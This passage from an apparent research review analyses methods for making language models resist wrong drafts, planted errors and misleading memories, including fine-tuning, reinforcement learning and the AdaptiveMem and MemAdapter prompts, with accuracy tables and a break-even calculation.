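A model that recognises a bad draft may still be influenced by it. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried to train GPT-OSS-20B to reject such a draft and then reason as if it had never seen it. They built 80,000 examples from mathematics problems, half with a correct draft and half with a wrong one. When the draft was wrong, they joined reasoning in which the model had correctly identified the error to a correct solution it had written without any draft. When the draft was correct, the example ended by reusing the draft's answer.

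The table shows accuracy in %. The 21.2% for HMMT 2025 differs from the 20.5% that the paper gives elsewhere for the same condition.

| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no draft | 51.9 | 51.9 | 40.2 | 58.6 |
| Original, wrong draft | 17.5 | 18.8 | 13.3 | 21.2 |
| Fine-tuned, wrong draft | 40.6 | 20.7 | 19.2 | 27.8 |
| Original, wrong draft, no instruction to check | 41.3 | 46.6 | 30.1 | 42.3 |
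| Original, correct draft | 73.1 | 73.6 | 70.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned, correct draft | 50.6 | 49.0 | 44.9 | 49.1 |

The rise from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024 is by far the largest gain, but it is based on ten problems. On the other three contests, training raised scores by 2 to 7 points, leaving the model 21 to 31 points below what the original model scored without a draft. On all four contests, the original model did at least as well as the trained one when the researchers left out the instruction to check the draft.

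The training worked better when the model detected the error. In those runs, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.5% to 52.9%, about the same as with no draft. It also rose on both HMMT contests but fell from 43.3% to 38.7% on AIME 2025.

Accuracy with correct drafts fell by 22 to 28 points. The training examples taught the model to copy the answer from any draft it classified as correct, so most of these failures probably began with the model classifying a correct draft as wrong. Accuracy over five attempts fell less, by 4 to 16 points. Another possible explanation is that the training made the model worse at mathematics in general. A score for the fine-tuned model with no draft would distinguish between these explanations, but Cheng and colleagues don't report one.

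Reinforcement learning on the same problems, with a reward only for the right final answer, improved scores by 2 to 5 points when the model was given a wrong draft. This reward doesn't indicate that the model should abandon the draft's approach, and a model that seldom reaches the right answer from a wrong draft gets few rewards to learn from.

### Training with planted errors

Nam and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning. They trained three small models (2 to 4 billion parameters) on multiple-choice questions that came with a wrong suggestion from the user or wrong earlier replies from the assistant, and rewarded right answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions without the errors.

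They report that training with errors raised accuracy by 43% after the assistant's mistakes and by 60% after the user's, compared with ordinary training. The average gains in their results are about 16 and 20 percentage points. The gains vary a lot, as the scores (%) for Qwen2.5-3B show.

| Test | No suggestion, untrained | Wrong suggestion, untrained | Wrong suggestion, ordinary training | Wrong suggestion, trained with errors |
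|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (used in training) | 91.4 | 71.6 | 14.4 | 91.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 28.8 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 27.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.1 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 16.9 |
| Social IQa | 70.0 | 35.1 | 34.8 | 41.9 |
| MotiveBench | 59.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 62.0 |

Training with errors brought the model back to about its clean-slate score on three of these tests and did little on the other two. Part of its advantage over ordinary training on ARC comes from how poorly ordinary training did there. The MMLU-Pro row may contain a copying error, because all four of this model's scores after training are the same whether the mistakes were the user's or the assistant's.

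The trained models may have learned to avoid whatever answer the context contains, instead of learning to ignore it. After three planted wrong replies, the trained Gemma-2-2B scored 33.8% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with only 14.1% without them. Ruling out the planted option and guessing among the other three would give 33.3%. The 14.1% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may also have had trouble with the answer format, which the planted replies would have shown it. A model that avoids answers in the context would do badly whenever a user suggested the right one, but Nam and colleagues didn't test the trained models with correct suggestions.

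The training also didn't reliably help the models correct themselves. Over three attempts at each GPQA-Diamond question without feedback, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 32.3% to 41.9% with this training and from 29.8% to 40.9% with ordinary training. The difference between the two kinds of training was similarly small for Qwen3-4B, and only Gemma-2-2B clearly did better. Untrained models also improved over the three attempts, which seems to conflict with the harm from invented histories, unless a question counts as solved once any attempt is right.

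Nam and colleagues attribute the weak result to the difference between recovering an ability and gaining one. Planted errors often accompany questions the model can already answer, so resisting the error is enough to get the question right. The model's own errors occur mostly on questions it can't answer, where resisting the error brings it no closer to the solution. They are also answers to which the model already assigned a high probability, unlike the randomly chosen options in the training prompts.

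### Rules for using memories

Errors in an agent's notes are harder to remove, because a note can be true and useful for one task but misleading for the next. Wang and colleagues address this with AdaptiveMem, a prompt added to an existing memory system. With this prompt, the model works out the current task from the latest message alone and keeps only the earlier material relevant to that task. If earlier material conflicts with the current request, the model puts established facts and safety first, then the current request.

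On a random sample of 200 cases from a benchmark of misleading memories, the AdaptiveMem prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 14.9 points with LightMem, 11.8 with the full conversation and 11.3 with EverMemOS. Qwen3-30B gained only 2.5 to 4.2 points. Over the whole benchmark, LightMem without the prompt had lowered Gemini's score by 15 points and Qwen's by 12 compared with no memory. The samples differ, so these figures don't show exactly how much of the loss remains, but the prompt clearly left most of Qwen's loss in place.

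The prompt also includes warnings about four risks, which are the benchmark's four categories. This amounts to describing the test to the model in advance, so the gains may be smaller for other kinds of traps.

On LongMemEval, an ordinary test of memory, AdaptiveMem raised scores in four of six settings and left them unchanged in the other two. This is encouraging, but it is easiest to see that a memory matters when the answer is plainly in the history, as it is in LongMemEval's questions.

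In October 2026, Ning, Meng and colleagues proposed a more elaborate method in *MemAdapter*. They argue that nobody can judge from a memory's content alone whether it is safe to use. Their example is a note that the user is a cardiologist. The note is a good reason to use technical language when explaining a new treatment guideline, but not to recommend the treatment the user prefers when a patient's test results favour another.

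MemAdapter handles such a note in three steps:

1. The model keeps the note fixed and imagines different tasks in which it might come up. For each, it writes down what the note can support and what it can't justify. It then merges the tasks in which the note has the same role, which leaves a short list of conditions and permitted uses.
2. The model compares this list with the actual request and the available evidence, and writes an instruction for how far the note may influence the answer.
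3. The model writes the answer together with a record of what supports each part, and checks the record before the user sees anything.

The first, "counterfactual" step varies the task, not the memory. A direct test for anchoring would compare the model's answers with and without the note, but the model never answers without it. The same model also decides what the note can justify, so a model that tends to defer to the user might write rules that are too generous.

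Ning and colleagues report consistent improvements with five memory systems on three benchmarks, including Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Their main tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a preliminary study, accurate and relevant memories lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%, and every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. Those percentages could have come from a sample of only 75 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

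Each step requires the model to generate more text. The list from the first step doesn't depend on the current request, so software could probably prepare it once, when it saves the note, and reuse it. The other two steps have to run for every answer.

### When does resistance pay?

The break-even calculation for an agent's notes applies here in reverse, because resistance pays only when enough of the earlier answers are wrong. If a remedy gains g points with wrong drafts and loses l points with correct ones, it raises average accuracy only if the share of wrong drafts is above

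l ÷ (g + l)

For the fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024, g is 23.1 and l is 22.5, so more than 49% of the drafts would have to be wrong for a net gain. With the average gain and loss over all four contests (9.4 and 25.0), the threshold rises to 73%.

Even above the threshold, another remedy may be better. The next table gives the expected accuracy (%) on AIME 2024 for two shares of wrong drafts. The last row shows the accuracy when every wrong draft is removed and every correct one is kept.

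| Policy | 20% of drafts wrong | 60% of drafts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, always sees the draft | 62.0 | 39.7 |
| Fine-tuned model, always sees the draft | 48.6 | 44.6 |
| Original model, never sees the draft | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| Original model, perfect sorting | 68.9 | 60.4 |

The fine-tuned model is never the best choice. If fewer than about 38% of the drafts are wrong, showing the original model every draft works better, and above that, showing it none works better. By the same comparison, the fine-tuned model is not the best choice on the other three contests either.

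Sorting the drafts does better than either policy, and it doesn't have to be perfect. If 20% of drafts are wrong, and a separate check removes 70% of those while keeping 90% of the correct ones, accuracy would be about 65%, three percentage points higher than with every draft shown. This assumes the check is equally reliable on easy and hard problems. In practice, the wrong drafts it misses are likely to be on the problems where the model most needs to start afresh.
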